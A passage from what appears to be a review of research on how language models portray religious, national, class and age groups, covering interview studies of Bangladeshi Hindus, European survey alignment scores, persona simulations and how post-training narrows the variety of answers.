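| Advaita (Shankara) | Yes. The difference is only apparent. |
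| Vishishtadvaita (Ramanuja) | Not quite. Souls are real and distinct, but they exist only as part of God. |
| Dvaita (Madhva) | No. The soul depends on God but is always separate. |
| Bengali Vaishnavism (Chaitanya) | Both. The soul is one with God and different from God, in a way that reason can't grasp. |

Under interpretive alignment, the system would explain that Hindus disagree, give each of these answers with its name, and separate the verses from commentators' interpretations. If the user insisted that only one of the schools was truly Hindu, the system wouldn't change its account to agree. It also wouldn't answer in the voice of a god. Participants had seen videos in which Krishna gives invented advice to teenagers in love, or the goddess Lakshmi threatens bad luck to anyone who doesn't share the post, and found these videos disrespectful and manipulative.

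An answer can name several schools and still follow a default selection. Introductions usually list the first three schools, and an answer that stopped there would leave out the one from Bengal.

Listing schools also isn't always helpful. The woman who wants a verse for a bad day at work doesn't need four theories of the soul, though a short note on whose reading she is getting would do no harm. To list schools reliably, the model has to know each one well. Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025), in *Sacred or Synthetic?*, asked models for the rulings of the four Sunni schools on 120 questions. In English, GPT-4o was fully correct on 56% of Hanafi rulings but only 37% of Maliki ones. That model is now old, but the result shows that an answer can give every school equal space and still be much less reliable about some of them.

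A harder objection is that believers may want their own tradition's answer rather than a survey of the options. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) scored models' advice by how well it upheld the user's faith, and counted it as a fault when models presented binding rulings as options. It tested five models on seven religious traditions and a secular one, with scores from −1 to 1. When the user's faith was unstated, the average scores of the best-served and worst-served traditions differed by 0.55. Adding one line that named the faith cut the gap to 0.31, although models often gave way when the user pushed back.

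The two approaches are compatible where a tradition is united, or where the user names a particular school. But a line describing the user as a "practising Hindu" doesn't show whether they believe the soul is the same as God. Kadous and colleagues had the same difficulty with Protestants. They kept to questions on which several Protestant traditions give the same advice, and dropped two that divide mainline and evangelical churches. Their benchmark has no Hindu section.

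Some developers avoid the problem by building a chatbot for one branch of a religion. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of WisQu, which is openly Shia, while most other Islamic chatbots follow Sunni thought. The paper warns that such chatbots can build trust within a community but also deepen divisions between communities.

Caste is difficult for interpretive alignment because a list of readings would have to include the one that defends hierarchy by birth. Das and colleagues don't want a system to present that reading neutrally. They want it to acknowledge how people experience caste and the danger of rationalising it. This seems right, but it rests on a moral judgement about caste and doesn't follow from respect for plurality.

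Researchers can at least test how models handle religious disagreement. *When AI Is Your Pastor* (2026), a Christian benchmark, includes a question from a user in a mixed-denomination family about how to compare infant baptism with the baptism of believers. It lists flattening the disagreement as a failure and gives 20% of the score for honest comparison. A Hindu benchmark could score the question about the soul the same way.

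### What 15 interviews can establish

The examples of the turban, the fish and the textbook answer about caste all come from one man. The example of the confused saint comes from one woman, and most of the complaint about schools of thought comes from another man. The 15 participants weren't a random sample, and Das and colleagues say they don't intend the findings to generalise. Even if the sample had been random, when one person in 15 reports a problem, the share of all Bangladeshi Hindus with the same experience could be anywhere from 0.2% to 32% (a 95% confidence interval).

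The interviews also cannot show how often a given model makes these mistakes, because participants seldom named the model and models changed a great deal over the two years of the study. Many of the examples are images and videos that other people made and posted. The person who made the Krishna video may have written Krishna's lines, and someone may have asked for a pale Rama.

Interviews help researchers find errors they wouldn't know to look for. Only someone who has heard of Ramthakur can notice that an answer is about the wrong person, and no existing survey would have suggested counting turbans. Interviews also show why an output matters to someone. For example, a chatbot lets a man read scriptures that his caste bars him from touching, which no accuracy score would reveal.

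Researchers could easily test several of the complaints. For example, they could ask current models for a hundred pictures of a Brahmin, with and without "in Bangladesh" in the prompt, and count how many show a turban. If naming the country fixed the pictures, the problem would be what the models draw by default. If it didn't, the models would probably lack the knowledge, and users couldn't fix the problem with better prompts.

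### A majority in one country, a minority in another

Hindus are the majority in India and a minority in Bangladesh, so a description based on Indian Hindus can be right about most Hindus worldwide but wrong about nearly all of those in Bangladesh. A worldwide average would hide the error because Bangladeshi Hindus are only about 1% of the total. The same portrayal can also harm a minority more. Participants worried that other religious communities would ridicule them over the sexualised goddesses, a greater worry for people whose neighbours mostly belong to another religion.

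Describing Bangladesh by its majority doesn't help its Hindus, since that majority is Muslim. *BanglaSocialBench* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, use the right words for relatives. For example, Bangladeshi Hindus call a father's sister *pishi*, and Muslims call her *fupu*. Each model used the wrong community's word between 24 and 65 times, and 11 of the 12 made this error significantly more often for one community than for the other.

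The paper contradicts itself about the direction of the errors. The main text reports that models mostly gave Hindus the Muslim words, but the note to the detailed results defines the larger group of errors as the reverse. If the main text is right, the models treat Bangladesh's Muslim majority as the default. If the note is right, a likely source is text from West Bengal, where most Bengali speakers are Hindu. The instructions told the models to follow Bangladeshi custom, and many of the questions also signalled the person's religion, so naming both the country and the religion doesn't reliably prevent the mistake.

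A better template for Bangladeshi Hindus could still leave some of them out. *The Politics of Fear and the Experience of Bangladeshi Religious Minority Communities* (2024), an earlier interview study, mentions the Matuas, a Hindu sect whose members come mainly from underprivileged castes and face marginalisation of their own. Das and colleagues did not press participants to reveal their caste or sect, so their study can't show whether Matuas would recognise themselves in what other participants described.

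## Class, religion and age in Europe

Finding out whose views a model shares requires a survey that records people's backgrounds as well as their opinions, such as the European Social Survey. Its eleventh round, in 2023 and 2024, covered people aged 15 and over in 29 European countries and Israel. Wightman and colleagues compared the answers of its 50,116 respondents with those of ten models, by country and by 15 social traits such as education, income, religion and age.

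The prompts named no country or persona, so the results show which people the models' answers resemble by default, not how well the models could portray a poor Bulgarian or a devout Muslim when asked.

### A score for each person

The ten models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, and two of the ten were the same Mistral model with different amounts of reasoning. Each model answered every question 20 times in English, and Wightman and colleagues used its most common answer. They then scored how close each respondent's answer was to it:

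alignment score = 1 − (distance between the two answers ÷ number of answer options)

One question asks whether gay and lesbian couples should have the same rights to adopt children as straight couples, on a scale from 1 (agree strongly) to 5 (disagree strongly). Suppose a model answers 1. A respondent who answers 2 is one step away and scores 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Someone who answers 4 scores 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, and someone who answers 5 scores 0.2. (At one point the researchers call the divisor the range of the scale. That would make it 4 instead of 5, and the score of 0.4 would become 0.25.)

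A person's overall score is the average over all the questions, which cover trust, politics, climate change, the European Union, gender equality, gay and lesbian rights, and personal values. The main analysis leaves out eight questions that at least one model refused to answer all 20 times. Some of the rest are alternative wordings of the same question, so each respondent has about 40 answers to compare. Moving one answer by one step on a five-point scale changes the average by 0.2/40, or 0.005. The gaps between groups are small numbers, so they are easier to interpret when compared with this change.

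A model's average score across all respondents is hard to interpret because a model can raise it by choosing middle options. The averages ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7. If people were spread evenly over a five-point scale, a model that always answered 3 would score 0.76 on average, and one that always answered 1 would score 0.6. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large tended to choose the middle. Wightman and colleagues therefore scored an imaginary model that always picks the midpoint. It matched some groups better than others, but these differences did not explain the main patterns.

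Using only the most common answer also hides how much a model's answers vary. DeepSeek V4 departed from its most common answer in about 5 of 20 runs, compared with about 1 for Claude Opus 4.6. When the researchers allowed for this variation, the average scores shifted but the gaps between groups stayed much the same.

However, they did not vary the prompts. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) used World Values Survey questions in three languages and found that asking a model to reason before answering, or changing how it selects its words, can make its values look more or less similar to people's.

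### Richer, better educated and less religious

| Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group | Gap | Equivalent to one step on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedes | Bulgarians | 0.0896 | 18 questions |
| Protestants | Muslims and Eastern Orthodox | 0.051 | 10 questions |
| People most comfortable on their household income | People finding it hardest to manage | 0.0385 | 8 questions |
| Women | Men | 0.0095 | 2 questions |

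Scores were higher for people of higher class, whichever measure of class was used. They rose with education, with a noticeable jump between master's degrees and doctorates. People with white-collar jobs or higher incomes also scored higher, as did people whose families had no money troubles when they were children. Unemployed people scored below average, though how far below varied greatly between models.

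Religion produced the widest gap of any social trait. Muslims scored 0.035 below average, the lowest of any group, while Protestants scored about 0.016 above average. Roman Catholics scored lower than Protestants, and religious people scored lower than non-religious people. People who did not feel part of their country's ethnic majority scored 0.01 below average. Differences by immigration background were smaller still (0.0068), with people of Western background above average and people of non-Western background below it.

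These gaps come from pooled data on people in 30 countries, so part of each gap may reflect differences between countries. Most Bulgarians are Eastern Orthodox, while Protestants are concentrated in northern Europe, where scores are high. Swedes are also more likely than Bulgarians to live comfortably on their incomes. But national differences can't be the whole explanation, because social traits considerably improved predictions of people's scores even after accounting for their country.

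People living on farms or in the open countryside matched the models better than residents of big cities, suburbs, towns or villages did, scoring 0.0145 above average. This doesn't fit the picture of models that resemble a well-off urban elite, though Wightman and colleagues found no overall trend from urban to rural. The gap may exist because isolated homes are more common in some high-scoring countries, but the published figure doesn't separate the effect of living in the countryside from the effect of the country.

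Scores don't rise or fall steadily with internet use either. The people who spend the most time online scored well, and so did those who spend the least. The heaviest users' high scores make sense if they write more of the text that models learn from. Data on internet use is missing for more than a fifth of respondents, so this result is less certain than the one for education.

### Sweden and Bulgaria

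Scandinavian and central European countries generally scored highest, and some Balkan and Baltic countries lowest. The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria was larger than the gap between groups that differ in any single social trait.

Wightman and colleagues tested whether some countries, such as Bulgaria, score lower simply because they have more people from low-scoring groups. They reweighted each country's respondents so that its mix of social traits resembled that of the whole sample. In a country with unusually few graduates, for example, each graduate counted for more. Reweighting reduced the standard deviation of the country averages by only 1% to 15%, depending on the model, so social make-up is probably not the main reason for the differences between countries.

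The method works less well for religion. It can give extra weight to the few Protestants in a mostly Orthodox country, but it can't increase their number, and after weighting, countries still differed more in religious denomination than in any other matched trait. The result is therefore good evidence that education and income don't explain the gap between countries, but weaker evidence that religion doesn't.

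The researchers also tried to predict each person's score from their country and the 15 traits, separately and together. Country alone explained between 7.3% (for Mistral Large) and 27.8% (for Claude Opus 4.6) of the variance. For every model, this was about as much as all 15 traits combined explained, or more. Country and the traits together explained 27.8% to 42.8%, so even for the most predictable model, country, class, religion and age left 57.2% of the variance unexplained.

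These figures are shares of the variance in how closely people match a model, so they aren't directly comparable with the shares of variance in human values that Fischer and Schwartz or Taras and colleagues reported. Averaging each person's score over 40 questions also reduces the effect of their one-off opinions, which tends to raise the share that country explains.

Letting each trait's effect vary with the other traits and with country improved the predictions only moderately. Having a degree seems to shift people's scores in much the same direction across Europe, as does having a low income, so a model's resemblance to educated people is not limited to a few rich countries.

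### Why country matters less for personal values

Country's share fell for most models when Wightman and colleagues used only the survey's 21 questions on personal values. In each, respondents say how similar they are to an imaginary person, such as someone who thinks it important to be rich or to follow family customs. Country then explained much less than the social traits did for the models from OpenAI and DeepSeek and for Mistral's medium-sized model. Claude Opus 4.6 was the clear exception.

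The wider set includes questions about the European Union, climate policy and gay couples, and a country's politics and media can change many people's views on these topics at once. Wightman and colleagues suggest that these questions partly measure the national political climate. The finding also fits older evidence that people's answers about sexuality depend much more on their country than their answers about the importance of family do.

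Two people can share a general value and disagree about what follows from it. A Swede and a Bulgarian might both say it is very important to treat everyone equally but give opposite answers on adoption by gay couples. Both would match a model whose answers favor equality when compared on the narrow set of questions, but only one would on the wider set. A researcher can therefore make nationality look more or less important by changing the questions, without changing the model.

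### Young and old

On average, the models matched the youngest and oldest generations less well than those in between. But the pattern differed between models, so the average does not show that models in general match middle-aged people best. For a young or old person, the quality of the match depends mainly on which model they use.

Earlier research found that models leaned more consistently towards the views of the young. In *The Generation Gap*, Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024) asked six models, including GPT-3.5, questions from the World Values Survey and compared the answers with those of six age groups in each of 62 countries. In the United States, the models were generally closer to younger people on most of 13 topics, with exceptions such as happiness and well-being. The lean was less evident in Ethiopia and Nigeria.

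Liu and colleagues' measure shows the direction of the lean toward the young better than its size. For each topic, they ranked the age groups by their distance from the model and checked whether the ranks rose with age. A model that was slightly closer to each younger group would get the same result as one that was much closer. They also found that a model's answer could be far from those of every age group, so being "closest to the young" may mean little. Because the 2024 study used different models, a different survey and a different measure, the mixed results in Europe don't prove that newer models have lost the earlier lean.

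Telling GPT-3.5 to answer as an American of a given age brought its answers no closer to that age group's on 8 of the 13 topics. It did better on a question about radio news, correctly reporting that older people listen more. More recent models can still get age differences backwards. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) found that two of three models portrayed older adults as lonelier than younger ones in some European countries, although surveys show the reverse.

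Liu and colleagues warn against fixing the problem by giving every older user the typical older person's answer. Older Americans are less likely than younger ones to get information from social media, but many still do. A model that assumed none of them do would match the age group's average better but flatten the differences within it.

### When a country's values change

A national average can shift because people change their minds or because younger generations replace older ones. A model with an outdated picture of a country may therefore also misjudge the views of its generations. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) tested whether four models could track shifts in national averages between about 1999 and 2023 in 40 countries, only a few of them European.

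This time the researchers asked the models what share of a country's people would choose each answer to a set of World Values Survey questions, with or without specifying a year. They then placed each country on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a focus on economic and physical security to a focus on tolerance, participation and quality of life.

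Given only a country's name, the models placed it fairly close to its latest surveyed position. The average error was 0.15 to 0.24 units, while the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of the map. The models were much worse at estimating how far countries had moved over time. For the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, including Germany, the Netherlands and Romania, they typically estimated only 45% (Claude Opus 4.8) to 68% (Qwen3.6-Plus) of the real distance.

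Six other countries, including Japan, India and Zimbabwe, had reversed course. The four models reproduced the reversal in four of 24 cases, one for each pairing of model and country. Claude correctly dated Zimbabwe's reversal to 2012, but the shift it showed was only 19% as large as the real one. Daryani and colleagues call it "temporal flattening" when a model treats a country's values at one moment as if they were permanent.

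They also estimate that the models' pictures of countries lag 4.5 to 7.0 years behind the latest survey, depending on the model. This finding is less convincing because they calculated the lag by finding which past survey best matched the model's picture of the country. The best match can't be later than the latest survey, so any error can only show up as a lag. Argentina's surveys took place in 1999, 2006, 2013 and 2017, so picking one at random would give an average lag of about 8 years.

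Across all the countries that moved, Claude's picture matched the latest survey best for 36% and GPT-5.5's for 42%, not far above the 30% or so expected from random picks. The figure for Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus was about 57%. Averaged over countries, all four models were closest to the latest survey, so the evidence that they underestimate change is stronger than the evidence that they reflect earlier surveys.

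Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt barely changed accuracy. The study compares national averages, so it can't show whether a model has missed a change among the young, the old or everyone.

### When a poor match is not a fault

Religious people's low scores depend partly on what the survey asks. Wightman and colleagues point out that most models either refuse questions about gender equality and gay rights or answer in favour of equal rights, so people with traditional views are bound to match them less well. Europeans disagree on these questions. According to Equaldex's *Support for the right of gay and lesbian people to live freely*, 91.7% of Swedes in the survey's 2020 round agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, compared with an average of 70.4% across 31 countries.

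Questions about gay and lesbian people and about relations between women and men probably explain only part of the religious gap. At most ten of the 40 or so questions in the main analysis cover these subjects. They could produce the whole gap of 0.051 only if Muslims' and Orthodox Christians' answers to all ten were, on average, a full step further from the models' answers than Protestants' were. A difference that large is plausible for adoption by gay couples, but less plausible for whether employers should dismiss people who insult women at work.

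A low score is hard to call a fault when it comes from a model's support for equal rights. To match opponents of gay adoption better, the model would have to move its answer towards theirs, and it would then be a worse match for gay couples who want to adopt. Das and colleagues took a similar position on religious defences of caste.

The case against this is that a few companies' models advise a very large number of people, and those companies have no obvious authority to settle moral disputes. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) recommends that models give a neutral answer, or sometimes refuse, on highly contested issues rather than mirror the population. A model can decline to take sides in conversation, but neutrality is harder on a survey scale, because answering "neither agree nor disagree" when asked whether gay people should be free to live as they wish is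 itself a position, and few people on either side share it.

The alignment score also leaves out much of what people might want from a model. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes three versions of pluralism: a model can present the range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular perspective on request, or match the distribution of opinion in a population. A model that supports gay adoption when it has to pick a number might still explain a conservative Muslim's objections accurately and without contempt. Its alignment score with that person would be low, but it would succeed at the first two kinds of pluralism, provided the objection counts as reasonable, which can't be determined by a survey.

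Some of the survey's questions are factual, so some answers are more accurate than others. One asks whether climate change has natural or human causes, and a model shouldn't depart from the scientific evidence to resemble a group that doubts it.

In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models 150 questions about matters such as grief, marriage and forgiveness, and found that only about 8% of the answers mentioned religion. The 1,125 Americans they surveyed had, on average, rated a religious reference as something an answer might contain. When asked how old the universe is, GPT-5.4 answered 13.8 billion years, and Wingate and colleagues list the lack of a creation story as an example of the omission.

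Their concern is stronger for personal advice. Someone who asks how to make up for a year of mistakes may find prayer or confession more useful than a list of habits to change, and mentioning these doesn't deny anyone's rights. But the 8% figure exaggerates the general problem, because the researchers kept only the 150 of 343 questions with the largest mismatch. The scoring was also stricter than its description suggests. GPT-5.4's reply about past mistakes counted as having no religious content even though it suggested talking to a "spiritual advisor".

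The class gap is harder to defend as a stand for equal rights. The European survey asks, for example, whether most people can be trusted or would take advantage if they got the chance. A person who has had insecure work and bad landlords may have good reasons to answer differently from a doctor or a professor, and neither answer is morally wrong. If models answer such questions more like the doctor, they present better-off people's experience as normal.

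Wightman and colleagues did not report the class and religious gaps separately for each topic, but they published their code. Other researchers could use it to recalculate the gaps without the questions on equal rights and climate change, and see how much of each gap remains on trust and personal values.

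## Lost variety when models stand in for survey respondents

The models in the European comparison answered without portraying anyone. Some researchers and companies do use persona prompts, to simulate a whole sample of respondents, because surveys of real people are slow and expensive. If 100 simulated women all describe their lives the same way, nobody can learn from them how women's lives differ.

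### Sixteen American identities

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared simulated and real people for 16 identities in the United States. The identities, such as Black women, baby boomers and people with impaired vision, were based on race, gender, combinations of the two, age and disability. For each identity, the researchers recruited 100 members of the group and 100 outsiders who imitated a member, for a total of 3,200 people.

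In July and August 2023 they also collected 100 answers per identity and question from each of four models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored. They told the models to "speak from the perspective of" a person with that identity living in America.

Everyone answered in their own words. One question asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. Others asked for opinions on political topics such as immigration and gun regulation, chosen because an earlier national survey had found large differences between the groups. Racial groups also judged whether messages were offensive, and gender groups rewrote gloomy sentences in a positive way.

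Variety is harder to measure in free text than in multiple-choice answers, so Wang and colleagues used four measures:

- the share of an answer's words and two-word phrases that occur in fewer than 5% of the other 99 answers
- the average distance between pairs of answers, after a program has turned each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning
- the total variance of those numbers
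- how many points of a five-point scale, such as conservative to liberal, the 100 answers cover.

All four models' answers varied less than people's on nearly every measure and for nearly every identity. Answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five points on the scale. When the models answered as non-binary people, they often described the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored. Real non-binary participants gave more complicated accounts. One uses both "he" and "they", and another wrote about misconceptions about who qualifies as non-binary.

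The second and third of the four measures are practically the same if the program scales every list of numbers to the same magnitude. The fourth is crude, because one odd answer in 100 adds as much as 50 ordinary ones. Participants also rated their own answers on the five-point scale, while GPT-3.5 rated the models' answers, so some of the gap on that measure could come from the difference in raters. The first measure has neither problem, but it counts differences in wording as well as in opinion.

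Another flaw in the data, chatbot answers mixed in with the human ones, probably makes the gap look too small. One of the researchers read eight sets of 100 supposedly human answers and judged that up to eight in a set came from a chatbot.

Later work suggests that models portray some groups more uniformly than others. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* found that when five models wrote self-descriptions as non-binary, Hispanic or Middle Eastern people, the descriptions varied less than those for other genders and ethnic groups. Self-descriptions as men were among the most varied. This part of the study compared personas with one another and not with real people, so it doesn't show how varied each group's descriptions should have been.

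### Answers that resemble outsiders' imitations

A simulated group's typical answer can also be wrong. To test for this, Wang and colleagues checked whether each model's answers were closer to those of group members or of outsiders imitating them. Using six measures of similarity and four models, they made 24 comparisons per question.

On the question about life in America, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On the two political questions, the same was true in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision, 27 for Generation Z and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. The tasks about offensive messages and gloomy sentences showed no such pattern.

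When asked about immigration and told to answer as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 replied that it couldn't fully see images of crowds at the border. The answer makes impaired vision the source of the person's political views, as a sighted person might imagine it to be.

Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because online text rarely identifies its author. A phrase such as "a blind person" may come from a blind writer or from someone writing about blind people, and a model has no reliable way to distinguish the two. White Americans seldom mention their own race, so text that mentions it may often come from others. The study didn't test this explanation directly, but one of its results is consistent with it. Prompts with typically Black names usually produced answers closer to those of Black participants than prompts with the words "Black man" or "Black woman" did.

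The counts overstate the evidence somewhat, because the six measures are based on the same answers. In addition, members and outsiders often didn't differ significantly from each other, so a model can be closer to the outsiders without being far from the members.

### Does the training loss cause flattening?

Wang and colleagues argue that flattening is inherent in how developers train language models. During training, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, and training adjusts the model to reduce this loss. They argue that this loss rewards more likely outputs and discourages a wide range of answers, so newer models trained the same way will have the same problem.

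The mathematics of the loss doesn't support this. Let pᵢ be the share of each answer in the training text, and qᵢ the probability that the model gives it. Then:

average loss = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ + Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) ≥ 0, and it equals 0 only if qᵢ = pᵢ for every answer

The term −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ doesn't depend on the model. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the true distribution exactly.

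In the imaginary country where 60% of people answer 1 and 40% answer 5, a model that gives those probabilities has an average loss of 0.67 (using natural logarithms). A model that puts 99% on answer 1 has a loss of 1.85, and one that puts 100% on answer 1 has an infinite loss. Scoring by accuracy would favour this last model.

Ziaei makes a similar mistake in stating that cross-entropy leads a model to predict the average answer of people with a given persona. Squared error has that effect, and here it is lowest for a model that answers 2.6.

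Tests of base models broadly agree with the mathematics. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) reports over 650 evaluations of base and post-trained models on trivia and mathematics questions. Base models that answered directly were generally well calibrated. When they gave their most frequent answer 70% of the time, it was right about 70% of the time. This shows that pretraining need not make a model overconfident, but because the questions have correct answers, it doesn't show that the same models match the distribution of opinion in a country.

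Flattening must then come from missing context, from later training or from the way researchers draw answers.

A model that reaches the lowest possible loss matches its training text, which can differ from the population. If most online writing by and about non-binary people concerns pronouns, a model that copied that writing perfectly would still give a narrow picture of their lives. And where the text doesn't reveal who wrote it, a model can't learn how opinions differ between groups. Wang and colleagues' observation that text rarely identifies its author therefore explains flattening better than their argument about the loss. The loss also can't explain why a model would turn an 80–20 split between Hindu and Muslim families into 94–6.

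The experiment can't separate the effects of missing context from those of later training, because all four models were chat models. One of them, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, represented models without alignment training because its makers had removed refusals and moralising from its training examples. But they had still trained it on example conversations, so it wasn't a base model.

### Base models and chat models

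In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions. They asked each model to pick an option according to stated probabilities, such as 70% for A and 30% for B, and repeated each request 200 times. The table shows the share of answers that would have to change to produce the requested distribution, averaged over five tasks.

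| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models were also unreliable, but every instruction-tuned version was worse. In OLMo 2, a model whose developers released a version from every training stage, the error rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences and 0.44 after reinforcement learning.

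A version of Qwen 2.5 trained on trillions of extra tokens of ordinary text, mostly for programming, had an error of only 0.17, slightly lower than the base model's. If predicting text were itself the cause, the extra training should have raised the error.

The Mistral result still supports part of the original argument. The model's developers say it was trained on example answers without a preference stage, and training on examples normally uses cross-entropy too. The loss is still lowest when the model matches the distribution of its training data, but that data now consists of the example answers. If each request comes with a single polished answer, the loss is lowest when the model is certain of that answer.

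Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, found that training with cross-entropy during supervised fine-tuning usually reduces variety. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, confirmed that output narrows, and attributed this to models neglecting rare patterns in the examples and forgetting some of what they learned earlier. The loss isn't inevitable. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), small models fitted to an artificial language with known probabilities could end up with too little or too much variety, depending on the starting model and the amount of data.

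Studies disagree about which stage of training does the most damage. In one family of Mistral models, Nakkiran and colleagues found that the version trained on examples was better calibrated than the version also given preference training. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025), by contrast, reports clear overconfidence after instruction tuning, regardless of the dataset. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) found that models trained on feedback generally showed less variety than models trained only on instructions. One proposed reason, listed in *Sample What You Say* (2026), is that preference data favours typical text.

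Picking A or B with stated probabilities is also an artificial task. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested three pairs of base and post-trained models on 59 economics questions from an American survey. The models answered in their own words, posing as Americans in general or as members of groups such as Republicans and Protestants. Another model then sorted the answers into the survey's four options.

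The base models' answers were closer to people's in all three pairs, with average Wasserstein-1 distances of 0.42 to 0.46, compared with 0.57 to 0.70 for the post-trained versions. Spreading answers evenly over the four options would have given a distance of 0.58, lower than two of the three post-trained models.

Within the pairs, base models shrank the gaps between groups to about 70% of their real size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them. A post-trained model's simulated Republicans and Democrats therefore disagree with each other too much, even though the answers within each group are too similar. By contrast, models that estimated everyday norms in 90 societies understated the differences by about half, possibly because they were estimating averages rather than answering in character.

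Base models are not an easy substitute, however. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) repeated survey experiments with both instruction-tuned and base models. The instruction-tuned models varied less than people did. The base models gave far more invalid answers and their responses were brittle, so some of their extra variety is noise.

### Twelve countries

Ziaei tracked how the spread of answers shrank during one model's training, using 10,000 answers from World Values Survey respondents in twelve countries. Each model received a persona of about 60 words and gave one answer per question. The six test questions were how important family is, whether men make better political leaders, how much confidence people have in religious institutions and in the government, and whether homosexuality and wife-beating are justifiable.

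The starting point was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B base model. Tulu 3 is a series of post-trained versions of it, one for each stage of training. The last row of the table shows the preference-trained version after Ziaei trained it further on answers to 15 other survey questions.

| Version | Accuracy | Spread ratio | WEIRD countries | Other countries | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 0.52 |
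| After training on examples | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| After preference training | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Preference-trained, then tuned on the survey | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

Training on examples removed half the spread and raised accuracy by less than one point. It also opened a gap, absent in the base model, between WEIRD and other countries. The later stages of general training changed little.

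Survey tuning cut the spread of the model's answers again, from 0.64 to 0.50, but it also moved them closer to people's answers on the scale, reducing the distance from 0.69 to 0.55.

The base model's 1.22 isn't ideal either, since its simulated people disagreed more than real people do. The base model received the persona and question as text to complete, while the other versions received them as a chat, so some of the drop from 1.22 to 0.59 may come from the change of format.

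Predicting each question's most common answer for everyone, whatever their country, is right 52.6% of the time. The eleven models without survey tuning received a detailed description of each person, yet only GPT-4o did better, and only slightly, at 52.8%. Even with survey tuning, no model matched the 63.2% accuracy of predicting the most common answer in each person's country.

### Nigeria and Britain

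As mentioned earlier, the survey-tuned Tulu kept 87% of the spread for Britain and 11% for Nigeria. It kept at least 70% in every WEIRD country and at most 60% elsewhere.

| Country | Accuracy | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 53.5% | 0.87 |
| Australia | 57.5% | 0.79 |
| United States | 53.1% | 0.73 |
| Germany | 56.9% | 0.71 |
| Netherlands | 58.9% | 0.70 |
| China | 53.9% | 0.60 |
| Brazil | 51.1% | 0.55 |
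| Bangladesh | 62.9% | 0.33 |
| Indonesia | 68.2% | 0.28 |
| Kenya | 51.7% | 0.25 |
| Ethiopia | 66.5% | 0.16 |
| Nigeria | 60.9% | 0.11 |

On accuracy alone, the model seems to portray Nigerians better than Britons. For each question, it gave almost the same answer for all Nigerians and was still right 60.9% of the time, so Nigerians must agree with one another fairly often on these six questions. That agreement may explain part of the gap between WEIRD and other countries.

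Differences in accuracy can't explain all of the lost variety. The model was right only 51.7% of the time in Kenya, about as often as in the United States, but it kept a quarter of the spread in Kenyan answers, compared with nearly three-quarters in American ones.

When asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always), the model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents. Kenyans' own answers varied widely, with a mean of 3.44 and a standard deviation of 2.95. GPT-4o also gave everyone the same answer. Ziaei suggests that preference training reinforced the socially desirable response. But 1 is also the most common answer worldwide, so a model tuned for accuracy would choose it even without that training.

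The survey omitted the same question in Britain, which inflates Britain's ratio. Britain's average covers five questions, while every other country's average includes a 0 for this one. Adding a 0 for Britain would lower its ratio from 0.87 to about 0.73, level with the United States.

The gap between WEIRD and other countries isn't universal. In Qwen 3.5 9B, a smaller model from Alibaba, it was at most 0.08 without survey tuning, and it disappeared when Ziaei trained the model on survey answers as examples. Ziaei suspects that models lose more spread for countries with less training text, but didn't measure how much training text each country has.

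### Why a higher temperature doesn't bring the variety back

Wang and colleagues tried to make GPT-4's answers more varied by raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. They tested this with GPT-4 standing in for the Black and White men and women in their study. At 1.4, the highest setting they tested, its answers became nonsense. The wording was as varied as people's, but the answers were still less varied than people's on the other three measures.

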